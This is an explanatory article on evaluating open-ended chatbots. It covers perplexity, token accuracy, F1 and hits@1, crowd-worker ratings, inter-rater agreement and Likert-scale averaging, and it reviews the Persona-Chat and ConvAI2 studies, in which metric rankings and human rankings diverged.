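# Human evaluation of chatbots: crowd ratings, attention checks and the limits of perplexity

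## How a chatbot's replies are scored, by formula and by people

A chatbot is a program that holds conversations with people in everyday language. Its developers can check whether a new version is better than the last in two broad ways. An automatic metric is a formula that scores the chatbot's replies by comparing them with replies that people wrote. In human evaluation, people judge the chatbot after reading its replies or talking to it themselves. Automatic metrics are faster, cheaper and repeatable, whereas human evaluators disagree with one another, but researchers still treat human judgement as the standard that a metric has to match.

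Open-ended chat is much less straightforward to evaluate than a task like booking restaurant tables, where a researcher can count the tables booked. Chat has no such goal, and a remark about someone's weekend has hundreds of good replies. Finch and Choi (2020) give this explanation in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, a survey of 20 papers on open-ended chatbots.

Developers also use human judgements to train chatbots, not only to rank finished ones. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe a final stage of training that uses pairs of possible replies. People usually label one reply in each pair as accepted and the other as rejected, and the developer trains the model to produce the accepted kind. A flaw in the ratings can therefore carry over into the chatbot's replies.

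### Perplexity and token accuracy

The chatbots at issue here run on language models, which take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write a reply, the program picks a token, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and picks again. This picking procedure is called decoding. It might always take the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

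Perplexity measures how well a model predicts words that people actually wrote. The researcher sets aside some human conversations that were not in the training data, gives the model one of them up to the point where a person is about to reply, and reads off the probability of the first token of that person's reply. The researcher then adds the person's real token to the text, whatever the model would have picked, and reads off the probability of the next one. At the end there is one probability for each of the N tokens in the reply, and

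perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token) ).

Perplexity is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of each probability, averaging the logarithms, changing the sign, and raising e to the result. This is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities together, inverting the product and taking the Nth root, where N is the number of probabilities.

Suppose a human reply has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The product is 1/64. Its inverse is 64, and the fourth root of 64 is about 2.83, which is the model's perplexity on that reply. This can be read as the model being, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity is better, and the best possible score is 1, which a model gets by giving every token a probability of 1.

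The root adjusts for length. Each further token multiplies the product by another number below one, so a long text always has a lower probability than its own opening, and without the root a model would look worse on long replies than on short ones. A single improbable token can still raise perplexity sharply. If the last token in the example had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.25, the perplexity would rise from 2.83 to about 11.2. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexity depends on how a model cuts text into tokens, so it is hard to compare two models that cut it very differently.

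Token accuracy uses the same procedure but keeps less of the information. It is the share of positions at which the model's most probable next token is the one in the human reply. If the human's token ranked first at the two positions where it had a probability of 0.5, and below another token at the two where it had 0.25, token accuracy is 2 out of 4, or 50 per cent. A human token that the model ranked second counts the same as one it ranked far lower. In *Understanding and adding metrics*, a guide to the dialogue-research toolkit ParlAI, Roller distinguishes token accuracy from plain "accuracy", which in that toolkit is the share of whole replies that match the human reply exactly. That share is close to useless for open conversation, since two people seldom answer a remark in identical words.

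### Word overlap and picking the true reply

The human reply stored in the test data is the reference reply. F1 compares it with a reply that the chatbot has written. Precision is the fraction of the chatbot's words that also occur in the reference reply, recall is the fraction of the reference reply's words that also occur in the chatbot's, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

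The score runs from 0, for no words in common, to 1, and does not depend on word order. ParlAI lowercases both texts and removes punctuation and articles before counting.

Hits@1 is the share of cases in which a model gives the true next reply the highest score among a set of candidates. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, their report on a chatbot contest, used 20 candidates, consisting of the true reply and 19 distractors drawn at random from the data. Random guessing would get 5 per cent.

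Not every metric works for every chatbot. Perplexity requires a model that assigns probabilities to words, and Hits@1 requires one that can score a reply it is given. F1 requires only the finished text, so it also works for a chatbot that picks its replies from a stored collection.

An invented exchange shows where all four go wrong. Someone writes that their sister is visiting at the weekend and they have no idea what to cook. The reference reply is "What kind of food does she like?" The chatbot answers "Lasagne feeds everyone, and you can bake it on Friday." Most people would call that a good answer, and some would find it more helpful than the reference reply.

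Its F1 is 0, because the two replies have no words in common. The nonsensical "What kind of sister does she like?" gets 0.86, because it shares six of its seven words with the reference reply, which is also seven words long.

Suppose one of the 19 distractors in a hits@1 test is "I always make lasagne when my family comes." A model that tends to name a dish may well score that line highest, and that counts as an error, even though the line would have been a good reply. Random distractors won't often fit this well, but the scoring method doesn't prevent it.

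In this example, each word of the reference reply counts as one token. The model gives most of its probability to openings that propose a dish, so "What" gets 0.01. After "What", the most probable next word is "about", as in "What about lasagne?", and "kind" gets 0.1. The model ranks each of the five remaining words first, with a probability of 0.5. Its perplexity is about 4.4 and its token accuracy is 5 out of 7. A second model that gave all seven words 0.5, and ranked each of them first, would have a perplexity of 2 and a token accuracy of 100 per cent. It would score better because it is more likely to ask the same question as one particular person. The lasagne reply affects neither measure, since perplexity and token accuracy never score the chatbot's own words.

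Researchers average a model's scores over thousands of exchanges, and a model that predicts human replies better on average may well be the better conversationalist. Collecting several human replies to each remark would make the scores less dependent on a single reply, but Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that there is typically only one. Only people's ratings can show whether the averages match what people think of a chatbot.

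### Who the raters are and what they rate

Most raters in this research are crowd workers, who are paid per task through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. A researcher posts a task, such as chatting with a program for a few minutes and then answering three questions, and sets the payment and the number of workers wanted. Researchers can also restrict a task to certain countries or to workers with a good record. Workers choose tasks, do them on their own computers and submit the results. The researcher approves the work and the platform handles the payment. Nobody supervises the workers in person, and some click through without reading, so many studies include attention checks to detect them.

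Instead of crowd workers, some groups use trained experts, often colleagues from the same institution. Smith and colleagues note that experts tend to agree with one another more than crowd workers do, but are harder to recruit, which makes the study harder for others to repeat. Neither experts nor crowd workers necessarily resemble the chatbot's intended users. A company can also release the chatbot to unpaid users and estimate their enjoyment from how long they talk to it or how often they come back. Those users have their own reasons for using the chatbot, though, and an outside group cannot easily repeat the experiment.

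Raters usually judge one quality at a time. Four matter most here.

- Consistency is whether the chatbot avoids contradicting itself, its persona (a character description that the researchers have given it) or the conversation so far. A chatbot that mentions its two dogs and later denies having pets fails on this.
- Naturalness is whether a reply reads like something a fluent person would say. Many papers call it fluency.
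- Engagingness is how much the rater enjoyed the conversation or would want to continue it.
- Usefulness is whether a reply helps the person do or learn what they wanted.

The labels vary more than this list suggests. Finch and Choi found 21 differently worded qualities in the papers they surveyed, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. Some were different names for the same quality. Papers also used a familiar name for something else, as when Li and Sun (2018) used "consistency" to mean that a reply was fluent and grammatical. Nine papers had people rate fluency, on scales of 0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10, so a score of 2 was full marks on one scale and close to the bottom on another. Comparing ratings across papers is therefore risky unless the question and the scale are the same.

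### How the rating task is set up

A Likert rating is a score on a short ordered scale, such as 1 to 5. Strictly, a Likert scale measures how far someone agrees with a statement, but dialogue researchers use the term for almost any short ordered scale. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two replies, or two conversations, and picks the better one. A chatbot's win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred it, so if they preferred chatbot A to chatbot B in 60 of 100 comparisons, A's win rate is 60 per cent.

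Smith and colleagues, drawing on earlier psychological work, argue that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at placing one on an absolute scale. This is the case for comparing chatbots in pairs instead of rating each one. Raters use a scale differently, so one may give a 4 where another gives a 3. The first chatbot a rater meets can also influence the scores of those that follow, and the pool of workers changes over time, so scores from different years may not be comparable. Researchers who use Likert ratings therefore often have to rate the old chatbots again alongside the new one. Pairwise comparison avoids some of these problems, but it requires many comparisons. Ten chatbots make 45 possible pairs, and each new chatbot has to be compared with the old ones. A win rate also shows only which of two chatbots people prefer, not whether either is good.

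Researchers must also decide when to ask for ratings. In per-turn rating, raters judge each reply as it comes, while in per-dialogue rating they judge the whole conversation at the end. Per-turn rating draws attention to small differences and shows where in a conversation the quality drops, but it can miss faults that only show up across several replies, such as asking the same question every few minutes. Per-dialogue rating can catch these, but it relies on memory. Psychologists have found that people give extra weight to what comes first (the primacy effect) and last (the recency effect), so raters may overlook a dull stretch in the middle.

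In what Finch and Choi call interactive evaluation, the rater chats with the program and then rates it. In static evaluation, the chatbot writes the last line of an excerpt from a conversation between two people, and a rater who took no part judges the result. Static evaluation is much cheaper and was the usual choice in their survey, where only two of the 20 papers had raters chat with the program. But a rater cannot tell from one line whether a chatbot repeats itself, forgets what it has heard or recovers from a misunderstanding, and an onlooker is poorly placed to judge how much someone else enjoyed a chat.

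As a compromise between these methods, raters can read complete conversations that other people have had with the chatbot. Researchers can then use the same conversations in several studies. Some researchers also use self-chat, in which the chatbot talks to a copy of itself. Smith and colleagues advise some scepticism about self-chat because no human steers the conversation, but they acknowledge that it has proved useful in practice.

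These choices can be combined freely. For example, a study can collect pairwise judgements of each turn from people chatting with the bot, or Likert ratings of whole dialogues from people reading the transcripts.

### Whether raters agree

If two people rate the same replies and their scores are unrelated, the average is not very useful. Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which different raters give the same item the same score, beyond what chance would produce. A small example in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) shows why correcting for chance matters.

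In his example, two raters, Meg and Owen, each give ten items a 0 or a 1. Suppose the items are chatbot replies, and a 1 means the reply contradicts something the chatbot said earlier. Both raters give the second reply a 1. Meg also gives a 1 to the ninth, and Owen to the first, third and sixth. Both give the other five replies a 0.

They agree on six replies out of ten, so raw agreement is 60 per cent. That sounds moderate. But 14 of the 20 scores are 0, and two people who scattered that many zeros at random would agree fairly often anyway. Krippendorff's alpha takes this into account:

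alpha = 1 − Do / De,

where Do is the disagreement observed and De is the disagreement to be expected by chance. Here Do is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. For De, put all 20 scores in a bag and draw two. The probability that they differ is 2 × (14/20) × (6/19), about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so Meg and Owen have barely done better than two people tossing weighted coins. Values below 0 are possible, and arise when raters disagree more than chance would have them do.

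The gap between raw agreement and alpha would be wider if Meg had flagged one reply as contradictory and Owen none. They would agree on nine replies out of ten, but Do and De would both be 0.1, so alpha would be 0. The only reply that either of them flagged would be the one they disagreed about. When a fault is rare, high raw agreement is very little evidence that raters can identify it consistently.

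On a scale of 1 to 5, a disagreement between 4 and 5 should matter less than one between 1 and 5, so alpha can weight disagreements by size. The interval version squares the distance, so 4 against 5 counts as 1 and 1 against 5 counts as 16. The nominal version treats all mismatches equally, and the ordinal version weights them by rank. In Krippendorff's example, which has four raters and some missing scores, the same data give 0.743 with the nominal version, 0.815 with the ordinal and 0.849 with the interval. A reported alpha is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used. As a rule of thumb, social scientists ask for at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

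A low alpha can mean that the raters were careless, that the question was vague, or that people simply differ, as one would expect when they rate how enjoyable a conversation was. Agreement does not prove that raters were paying attention. Two workers who give every reply a 5 agree perfectly, but alpha is then undefined (zero divided by zero) because their scores do not vary.

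## Persona-Chat (2018): rating fluency, engagingness and consistency from 1 to 5

Much of the later work on rating chatbots follows the pattern of *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018), in which crowd workers chatted with a program, scored its fluency, engagingness and consistency from 1 to 5, and then guessed which character it had been playing. The researchers were trying to fix common faults in the chatbots of the time, which had no stable personality, forgot what their partner had told them and often gave generic replies such as "I don't know".

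To fix this, they gave the chatbot a persona. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write 1,155 personas, each with at least five short sentences such as "I am a vegetarian" or "I like swimming". They then paired workers at random, gave each a persona and asked them to get to know each other. The dataset, Persona-Chat, has 10,907 conversations, and the ConvAI2 contest later used it. Other workers reworded every persona, so that "I like basketball" might become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan".

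The researchers trained generative models, which write a reply word by word, and ranking models, which pick a reply that a person wrote in an earlier conversation, on these conversations. Their best ranking model, a key-value memory network, stores past conversations and the replies that followed. It finds the stored conversations most like the current one and uses their replies to score the candidate replies. If it has a persona, it first finds the persona sentences most relevant to the conversation and includes them in that search.

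For the human evaluation, the researchers repeated the set-up they had used to collect the data, but put a chatbot in the place of one of the two workers. They did not tell the other worker. After the chat, that worker answered four questions:

- Fluency, from 1 ("not fluent at all") through 3 ("OK") to 5 ("extremely fluent").
- Engagingness, "disregarding fluency", from 1 ("not engaging at all") through 3 ("OK") to 5 ("extremely engaging").
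- Consistency of the partner's persona, from 1 to 5. The instructions gave an example of inconsistency: "I have a dog" followed by "I have no pets".
- Which of two personas the partner had. One was the true persona and the other was picked at random.

Only 1, 3 and 5 had labels, so workers had to decide what a 2 or a 4 meant. The table gives the main results, with 100 conversations for each chatbot. Standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread around the mean, are in brackets. For comparison, workers also rated another worker.

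| Partner | Persona | Perplexity | Hits@1 | Fluency | Engagingness | Consistency | Persona guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another worker | yes | – | – | 4.31 (1.07) | 4.25 (1.06) | 4.36 (0.92) | 95% |
| Generative model | no | 38.08 | 0.092 | 3.17 (1.10) | 3.18 (1.41) | 2.98 (1.45) | 51% |
| Generative model with persona memory | yes | 34.54 | 0.125 | 3.08 (1.40) | 3.13 (1.39) | 3.14 (1.26) | 72% |
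| Key-value memory network | no | – | 0.349 | 3.81 (1.14) | 3.88 (0.98) | 3.36 (1.37) | 59% |
| Key-value memory network | yes | – | 0.511 | 3.97 (0.94) | 3.50 (1.17) | 3.44 (1.30) | 81% |
| Model trained on Twitter | no | – | – | 3.21 (1.54) | 1.75 (1.04) | 1.95 (1.22) | 57% |

Zhang and colleagues treat the human scores, which are well short of 5, as the upper limit for a chatbot. Even with a human partner, 5 per cent of workers picked the wrong persona. If they were all guessing, about 10 per cent of all workers were guessing, because half of the guesses would be right. But workers could also make this mistake if the partner hardly mentioned the persona they had been given.

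### Better prediction without more enjoyment

Giving the key-value network a persona raised its hits@1 from 0.349 to 0.511, so it picked out the true reply about half the time instead of a third, but its engagingness fell from 3.88 to 3.50. Adding a persona memory to the generative model improved its perplexity from 38.08 to 34.54, but its engagingness barely changed, from 3.18 to 3.13. A developer who looked only at the automatic metrics would have chosen the persona version of both models, although workers found neither model more engaging with a persona.

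Part of the gain in hits@1 came from shared vocabulary. With the reworded persona instead of the original, the key-value network's hits@1 was 0.351, almost the same as with no persona. A simple word-matching search program scored 0.214 with no persona, 0.410 with the original and 0.207 with the reworded one. Workers had evidently reused words from their own personas, although the researchers' software blocked verbatim copying. A model given "I like basketball" can pick out the reply that mentions basketball from among 19 random distractors, but that skill does little to keep a partner interested.

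The persona may also have made the chatbot talk about itself too much. Zhang and colleagues tried to work out each worker's persona from the chatbot's messages alone, and did better when the chatbot had no persona. They suggest that a chatbot without one may have paid more attention to its partner's interests. In early conversations between humans, workers also talked about their own personas so much that the researchers added an instruction to ask questions as well as answer them.

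Chen, Papangelis and colleagues (2023) also found, in *PLACES*, that better prediction did not make a chatbot more enjoyable. They trained copies of one small chatbot on different sets of conversations. One copy had a perplexity of 120.2 on a test set of everyday dialogues and another had 87.05, but workers who chatted with both found the first significantly more interesting.

### How certain the differences are

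Zhang and colleagues wrote that high variance in the raters' scores obscured the subtler differences between models. Readers can use the published standard deviations to check how much it did.

The standard error of a mean is its typical distance from the mean that unlimited ratings would give. For 100 ratings, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of 100. For the key-value network's engagingness, that is 0.098 without a persona and 0.117 with one, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.098² + 0.117², or 0.153. The drop of 0.38 is about 2.5 standard errors. If the persona had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about once in 80 tries.

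That is fairly good evidence, but the study made six such comparisons, with three ratings for each of two pairs of models. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one gap that large would be about 7 per cent. They are not quite independent, because the same worker gave all three scores. The drop is probably real, but the experiment would need to be repeated to confirm it.

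The evidence on consistency is much weaker. The key-value network gained 0.08 (standard error 0.189), or about 0.4 standard errors, and the generative model gained 0.16, or about 0.8. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that annotators scored models with a persona as more consistent, "although not more engaging". Their data are compatible with no gain in consistency. For a true difference of 0.08 to equal two standard errors, they would have needed about 2,200 conversations per chatbot.

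The persona guess gave a clearer result from the same number of conversations. Accuracy rose from 59 to 81 per cent for the key-value network and from 51 to 72 per cent for the generative model, both increases of more than three standard errors. The question has a right answer, so how generously a worker scores does not affect the result. Workers could tell who the chatbot was supposed to be, even though their consistency scores hardly changed.

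The ratings also showed large differences. The model trained on Twitter messages scored 3.21 for fluency, slightly above the generative model trained on Persona-Chat, but its engagingness score of 1.75 was about eight standard errors below the Persona-Chat model's 3.18. Models trained on film and television subtitles scored between 2.1 and 2.3 for engagingness. A study with 100 conversations can show that one kind of training data makes a chatbot much better at conversation, but it is too small to rank close variants of one chatbot.

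In 2023, Chen and colleagues also found little difference between the ratings of three versions of their chatbot. Mean ratings ran from 3.52 to 3.68 for naturalness, from 3.32 to 3.65 for consistency and from 3.65 to 3.88 for engagingness. Of the seven qualities rated, only interestingness showed a statistically significant difference.

### Averaging a scale of ranks

Strictly, a score from 1 to 5 is a rank, so a 4 is better than a 3, but the scale doesn't define how much better. All these calculations treat the scores as quantities. Averaging them assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5, and that one worker's 3 means the same as another's.

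If the steps between ratings are unequal, the average can put the wrong chatbot first. Suppose ten workers all give chatbot A a 3, while chatbot B gets six 4s and four 1s. A's mean is 3.0 and B's is 2.8. But if workers feel the step from 3 to 4 is three times as large as each step below it, the ratings 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be scored as 0, 1, 2 and 5. A's average is then 2 and B's is 3, so B is ahead on the same ratings. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) argues that averaged Likert ratings can reverse the true preference between two systems, and that nobody can verify whether a rater perceives the steps as equal.

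Researchers seldom defend the assumption that the steps on a rating scale are equal. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 135 conference papers on computer-written text from a ten-year period and found several departures from good practice. *The Authenticity Gap* cites a 2019 count of 38 papers with Likert scales, in which 31 treated the steps as equal and only one gave a reason.

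There is a case for averaging, though. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) reports mean naturalness scores for sentences that crowd workers wrote, and relies on methodologists who have defended the practice for Likert scales. One of them, Norman (2010), wrote that researchers could use the usual statistics "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". Averages are also easy to read and compare. If more workers give one chatbot at least a 2, at least a 3 and so on up the scale, its average is higher however the steps are spaced.

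*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) says the dispute has lasted nearly a century. It recommends ordinal regression to researchers who study how people use computers. This method assumes that each rater's opinion lies somewhere on a continuous line, which cut-off points divide into the five scores. The cut-offs are estimated from the data, so the steps can have different widths. Ordinal regression takes more work than averaging, and its results are harder to explain.

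For Persona-Chat, the choice of method matters less than the number of conversations. The Twitter model would rank below the others on engagingness under any plausible spacing of the rating points, and a consistency gain of 0.4 standard errors is too small to count as a finding under any method. Only the 0.38 drop in engagingness might depend on the spacing, because the scores with a persona were also more spread out. Checking this would require the number of workers who gave each score, but the published table has only means and standard deviations.

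People may not all mean the same thing by a 3. Finch and Choi took 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition for universities, with 20 for each overall score that users had given from 1 to 5. One of the two researchers then rated the same conversations, and gave 36 of them a 1 and three a 5. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as alpha does, was 0.13. Part of the disagreement may be because the users took part in the conversations, while the researcher read them afterwards.

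If each chatbot in a study has a similar mix of harsh and generous raters, the differences between raters add noise without favouring any chatbot. That mix may differ between studies, which can bias comparisons between their scores. In Persona-Chat, only the worker who took part in a conversation rated it, so there was no second score to use in calculating agreement between raters.

### What the three words mean

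Zhang and colleagues measured consistency narrowly, as whether the partner kept to one persona. Finch and Choi define it as not contradicting anything else known about the system. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (Liang and Li, 2021) widens it to agreement with all known information, including common sense. A chatbot that keeps to its persona but places Paris in Italy would be consistent by Zhang and colleagues' definition but not by Liang and Li's.

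Liang and Li surveyed 105 papers from six conferences between 2016 and 2020 and found more than 27 evaluation criteria. Forty papers had people rate overall quality, 34 fluency, 11 consistency, 11 engagingness and 7 naturalness. Nearly half of the papers that rated "fluency" actually measured grammar or naturalness. Luo and colleagues (2018) asked whether each sentence was grammatically correct. Sinha and colleagues (2020) asked "How naturally did this user speak English?" Feng and colleagues (2020) asked how likely it was that a human had produced the reply. A blunt, ungrammatical text message could score badly on the first question and well on the last.

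Engagingness has fewer competing definitions, but surveys disagree about whether to keep it. In the chatbot papers Liang and Li read, it meant willingness to continue the conversation. They leave it out of their five recommended criteria (readability, relevance, consistency, informativeness and naturalness). They argue that nobody can judge it from a single reply, which is all raters see in static evaluation. Finch and Choi keep it, but their definition also requires the reply to fulfil the user's conversational goals, which brings it close to usefulness. Liang and Li's argument does not apply to Persona-Chat, where raters had held whole conversations.

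Liang and Li define naturalness as how plausible it is that a human wrote the reply. Even an agreed definition like this one leaves room for interpretation, as Lee, DeLucia and colleagues showed in *Common Law Annotations* (2023). They gave six pairs of researchers the same definition of humanlikeness, "The degree to which the output could have been produced by a human", and asked each pair to write detailed instructions for rating replies. Two pairs told raters to ignore the remark that the chatbot was answering, so a reply that repeated it could score high. Two other pairs took the remark into account and marked such a reply down.

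Crowd workers then rated replies using these instructions. The researchers had already selected workers who agreed with them in a trial, with an average kappa above 0.7. Across the four pairs, agreement on humanlikeness averaged 0.37 between workers with the same instructions and 0.22 between workers with different ones. For appropriateness, whether a reply suits its context, the figures were 0.42 and 0.38. The gap was smaller because all the pairs had understood the word in much the same way. Careful instructions can therefore raise agreement within a study while making its ratings differ from those of equally good studies.

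Terms and procedures also vary in evaluations of other computer-written text. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey of 165 papers that found 204 named qualities and reduced them to 71. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (August 2026) still describes the terms and procedures as varying considerably from study to study.

### Naturalness in 2026

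Naturalness now often means passing for a person. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) rates a chatbot's replies on a five-point scale from "Machine-like output" to "Indistinguishable from human". Replies that make sense but sound too formal or like a textbook get a 3. Perfect grammar could lower a chatbot's score on this scale, whereas the grammar questions in the 2018 papers rewarded it.

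In *Conversational Speech Naturalness Predictor* (2026), at least five people score each recorded spoken conversation from 1 ("not natural at all") to 5 ("indistinguishable to humans"). They give separate scores to the whole conversation and to the system's speech. They hear both speakers for both scores, so interrupting or pausing at the wrong moment can lower the system's score even if its voice is convincing.

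In *HAL* (2026), people talk to two chatbots side by side, for at least two turns each, and say which seems more human instead of rating naturalness on a scale. Answers range from "Certainly A" through a tie to "Certainly B". The study collected 326 comparisons and then asked participants what they had based their choices on, because the question let them decide that for themselves. A 2022 experiment directly tested whether side-by-side choices detect differences better than Likert ratings.

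*Eval4Sim* (2026) uses the same word for an automatic score. A program checks whether each message follows sensibly from the one before and whether it fits the speaker's persona, and a formula combines the results. The score also covers contradictions, so it includes what Zhang and colleagues called consistency. Its benchmark for natural conversation is Persona-Chat itself, in which paid strangers played invented characters.

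Human raters still disagree a great deal. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) wanted to test chatbots on realistic simulated users, so they had 38 Prolific workers judge whether the simulated messages sounded natural. Three workers rated each message on a four-point scale from "completely natural" to "not at all natural". By majority vote, 82.1 per cent of 421 messages were natural, and all three raters agreed that a message was unnatural in only 2.6 per cent of cases. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.069. It was low partly because so few messages were unnatural, but workers also had very different thresholds. One called 11.9 per cent of the messages natural, and another called all of them natural.

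In *FATE-5* (2026), a study of chatbots with adjustable personalities, 59 workers rated whole conversations for naturalness from 1 to 5, and the interval version of alpha was 0.45. That is also well below 0.667, the usual floor for tentative conclusions. But about 20 workers rated each conversation, and averaging cancels much of their disagreement. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k ratings as

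k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one rating. If alpha stands in for r, 20 ratings at 0.45 give 0.94. Three ratings at the 0.069 of Zheng and colleagues give only 0.18, so their majority votes are a weak guide to any single message.

Adding raters per conversation does not make up for having too few conversations. In *FATE-5*, each version of the chatbot contributed just ten. If those ten were unusually good or bad, 20 careful raters would score them more precisely, but the scores would still misrepresent the chatbot's usual quality.

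## ConvAI2 (2018): a contest in which the metrics and the crowd chose different winners

Researchers had reason to distrust automatic metrics before Persona-Chat appeared. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared nine of them with people's ratings of individual replies. The researchers took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from an archive of technical help for the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five possible next replies: one from a person, three from chatbots and one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable), and the researchers then dropped two who agreed too little with the rest.

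Six of the nine metrics measure word overlap with the reference reply. The best known, BLEU, comes from machine translation and counts the runs of words that two texts share. BLEU-2, for example, counts runs of one and two words. The other three metrics compare words by meaning, so a near-synonym gets some credit.

Liu and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to compare each metric's ranking of the replies with the volunteers' ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the Twitter replies, the nine metrics scored between 0.12 and 0.36, with BLEU-2 the highest. For the Ubuntu replies, the highest score was 0.12, and none of the nine was distinguishable from 0. When the researchers split the volunteers into two random halves, the halves correlated at about 0.95 on both sets, so disagreement among the volunteers does not explain the metrics' low scores.

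Even the 0.36 was partly due to trivial matches. It fell to 0.20 once the researchers removed punctuation and very common words. They also give an example of a sensible reply that gets a BLEU score of 0 because, like the lasagne reply, it shares no words with the reference reply.

With 100 replies in each set, a correlation of 0.2 has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so the study can't show which metric is least bad. It also tested agreement on single replies. Averaging over many replies cancels out some errors, but not a metric's consistent bias towards one kind of chatbot. On the Ubuntu data, the three meaning-based metrics separated some chatbots from others by wide, statistically clear margins, although their scores had no detectable relation to the volunteers' ratings.

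The ConvAI2 contest used perplexity, hits@1 and F1. Liu and colleagues' warning applied most directly to F1, another word-overlap score. They had left out perplexity because it does not score individual replies and cannot be computed for every chatbot. They had also left out tests like hits@1.

### How the contest worked

The contest ran from April to December 2018, and its organisers came from Facebook AI Research, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and several other universities. Twenty-three teams entered chatbots that could make small talk in the style of Persona-Chat. In the first round, Dinan and colleagues scored the entries on 1,015 conversations that the teams had never seen, with 100 new personas. Not every team had a score on every metric.

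The top three teams on each of the three metrics went through to the second round. Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, was first on every metric, so the nine places went to seven teams. One of them, High Five, chose not to continue.

In the second round, Mechanical Turk workers chatted with the six remaining chatbots, holding 100 conversations of four to six turns with each. After each conversation, the worker answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale of 1 to 4 and guessed which of two personas the chatbot had been given. The organisers had originally planned to ask about fluency, consistency and engagingness on a scale of 1 to 5, as in Persona-Chat, according to the contest web page, now titled *SCAI workshop @ EMNLP 2020*.

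The human ratings decided the grand prize, $20,000 of credit for further work on Mechanical Turk. The winner on the metrics received $5,000 of computing time. According to the contest instructions in ParlAI, the organisers used the same submitted code in both rounds, so the two rankings can't differ because teams entered one model for the metrics and another for the conversations.

### Two rankings

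The table combines the results of both rounds, in order of engagingness. Hits@1 and F1 are percentages. The baseline is the organisers' key-value memory network, the type of ranking model that did best in Persona-Chat.

| Chatbot | Perplexity | Hits@1 | F1 | Engagingness (1–4) | Persona guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another worker | – | – | – | 3.48 | 96% |
| Lost in Conversation | – | 17.1 | 17.77 | 3.11 | 90% |
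| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 | 98% |
| Little Baby | – | 64.8 | – | 2.44 | 79% |
| Baseline | – | 55.2 | 11.9 | 2.44 | 76% |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.94 | 13.8 | 16.91 | 2.33 | 93% |
| Happy Minions | 29.01 | – | 16.01 | 1.92 | 46% |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | – | 18.39 | 1.6 | 93% |

Hugging Face had the best score on every automatic metric, and its perplexity was little more than half that of its nearest rival, but Lost in Conversation won the contest on the crowd's ratings. Dinan and colleagues report that its lead of 0.43 over Hugging Face was statistically significant. Correcting for harsh and generous raters did not change the order of the chatbots.

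The largest contrast is in hits@1, where the winner scored 17.1 and the runner-up, Hugging Face, scored 80.7. Most of that gap probably reflects how the teams trained their models. Both started from GPT, an early OpenAI language model. As Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019) explain in *TransferTransfo*, the Hugging Face team then trained its copy to do two tasks at once. The model had to predict the next word and also pick out the true next reply from among a few random ones, which is essentially the hits@1 test.

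To measure how much this second task matters, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *You Impress Me*, also built a chatbot on GPT and trained it with and without the task. Its hits@1 was 68.7 with the task and 17.6 without it, while its F1 barely changed, from 18.14 to 18.11. Lost in Conversation's hits@1 of 17.1 is close to the lower figure. A low hits@1 may therefore mean only that the model wasn't trained to choose among candidate replies, which it never has to do when it writes its own.

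Most models also scored lower on hits@1 when Dinan and colleagues added the partner's own last message to the candidate replies, with Hugging Face's score falling the least. People rarely answer a message by repeating it, so the extra candidate should have made no difference, but the models had evidently learned to favour replies that share words with the previous message.

ConvAI2 is weaker evidence against perplexity. Lost in Conversation has no perplexity score, although it was a generative model and could have had one, so the contest can't show that people preferred a chatbot with a worse perplexity. Of the four finalists out of six that do have a score, Hugging Face had the lowest perplexity and the highest rating, and ADAPT Centre was last on both. Of the other two, Mohd Shadab Alam and Happy Minions, the one with the lower perplexity got the lower rating, but their perplexities differ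 by less than 1.

Perplexity thus puts five of the six possible pairs in the same order as the crowd. That is mildly encouraging, but four chatbots are too few to conclude much from, since a random order would match the crowd on at least five pairs one time in six.

Wolf and colleagues suggest that their perplexity was so low partly because some of the data was easy to predict. Many conversations open with a greeting such as "Hello, how are you?", and speakers borrow from their persona sentences. A model can lower its perplexity on such passages without getting better at conversation.

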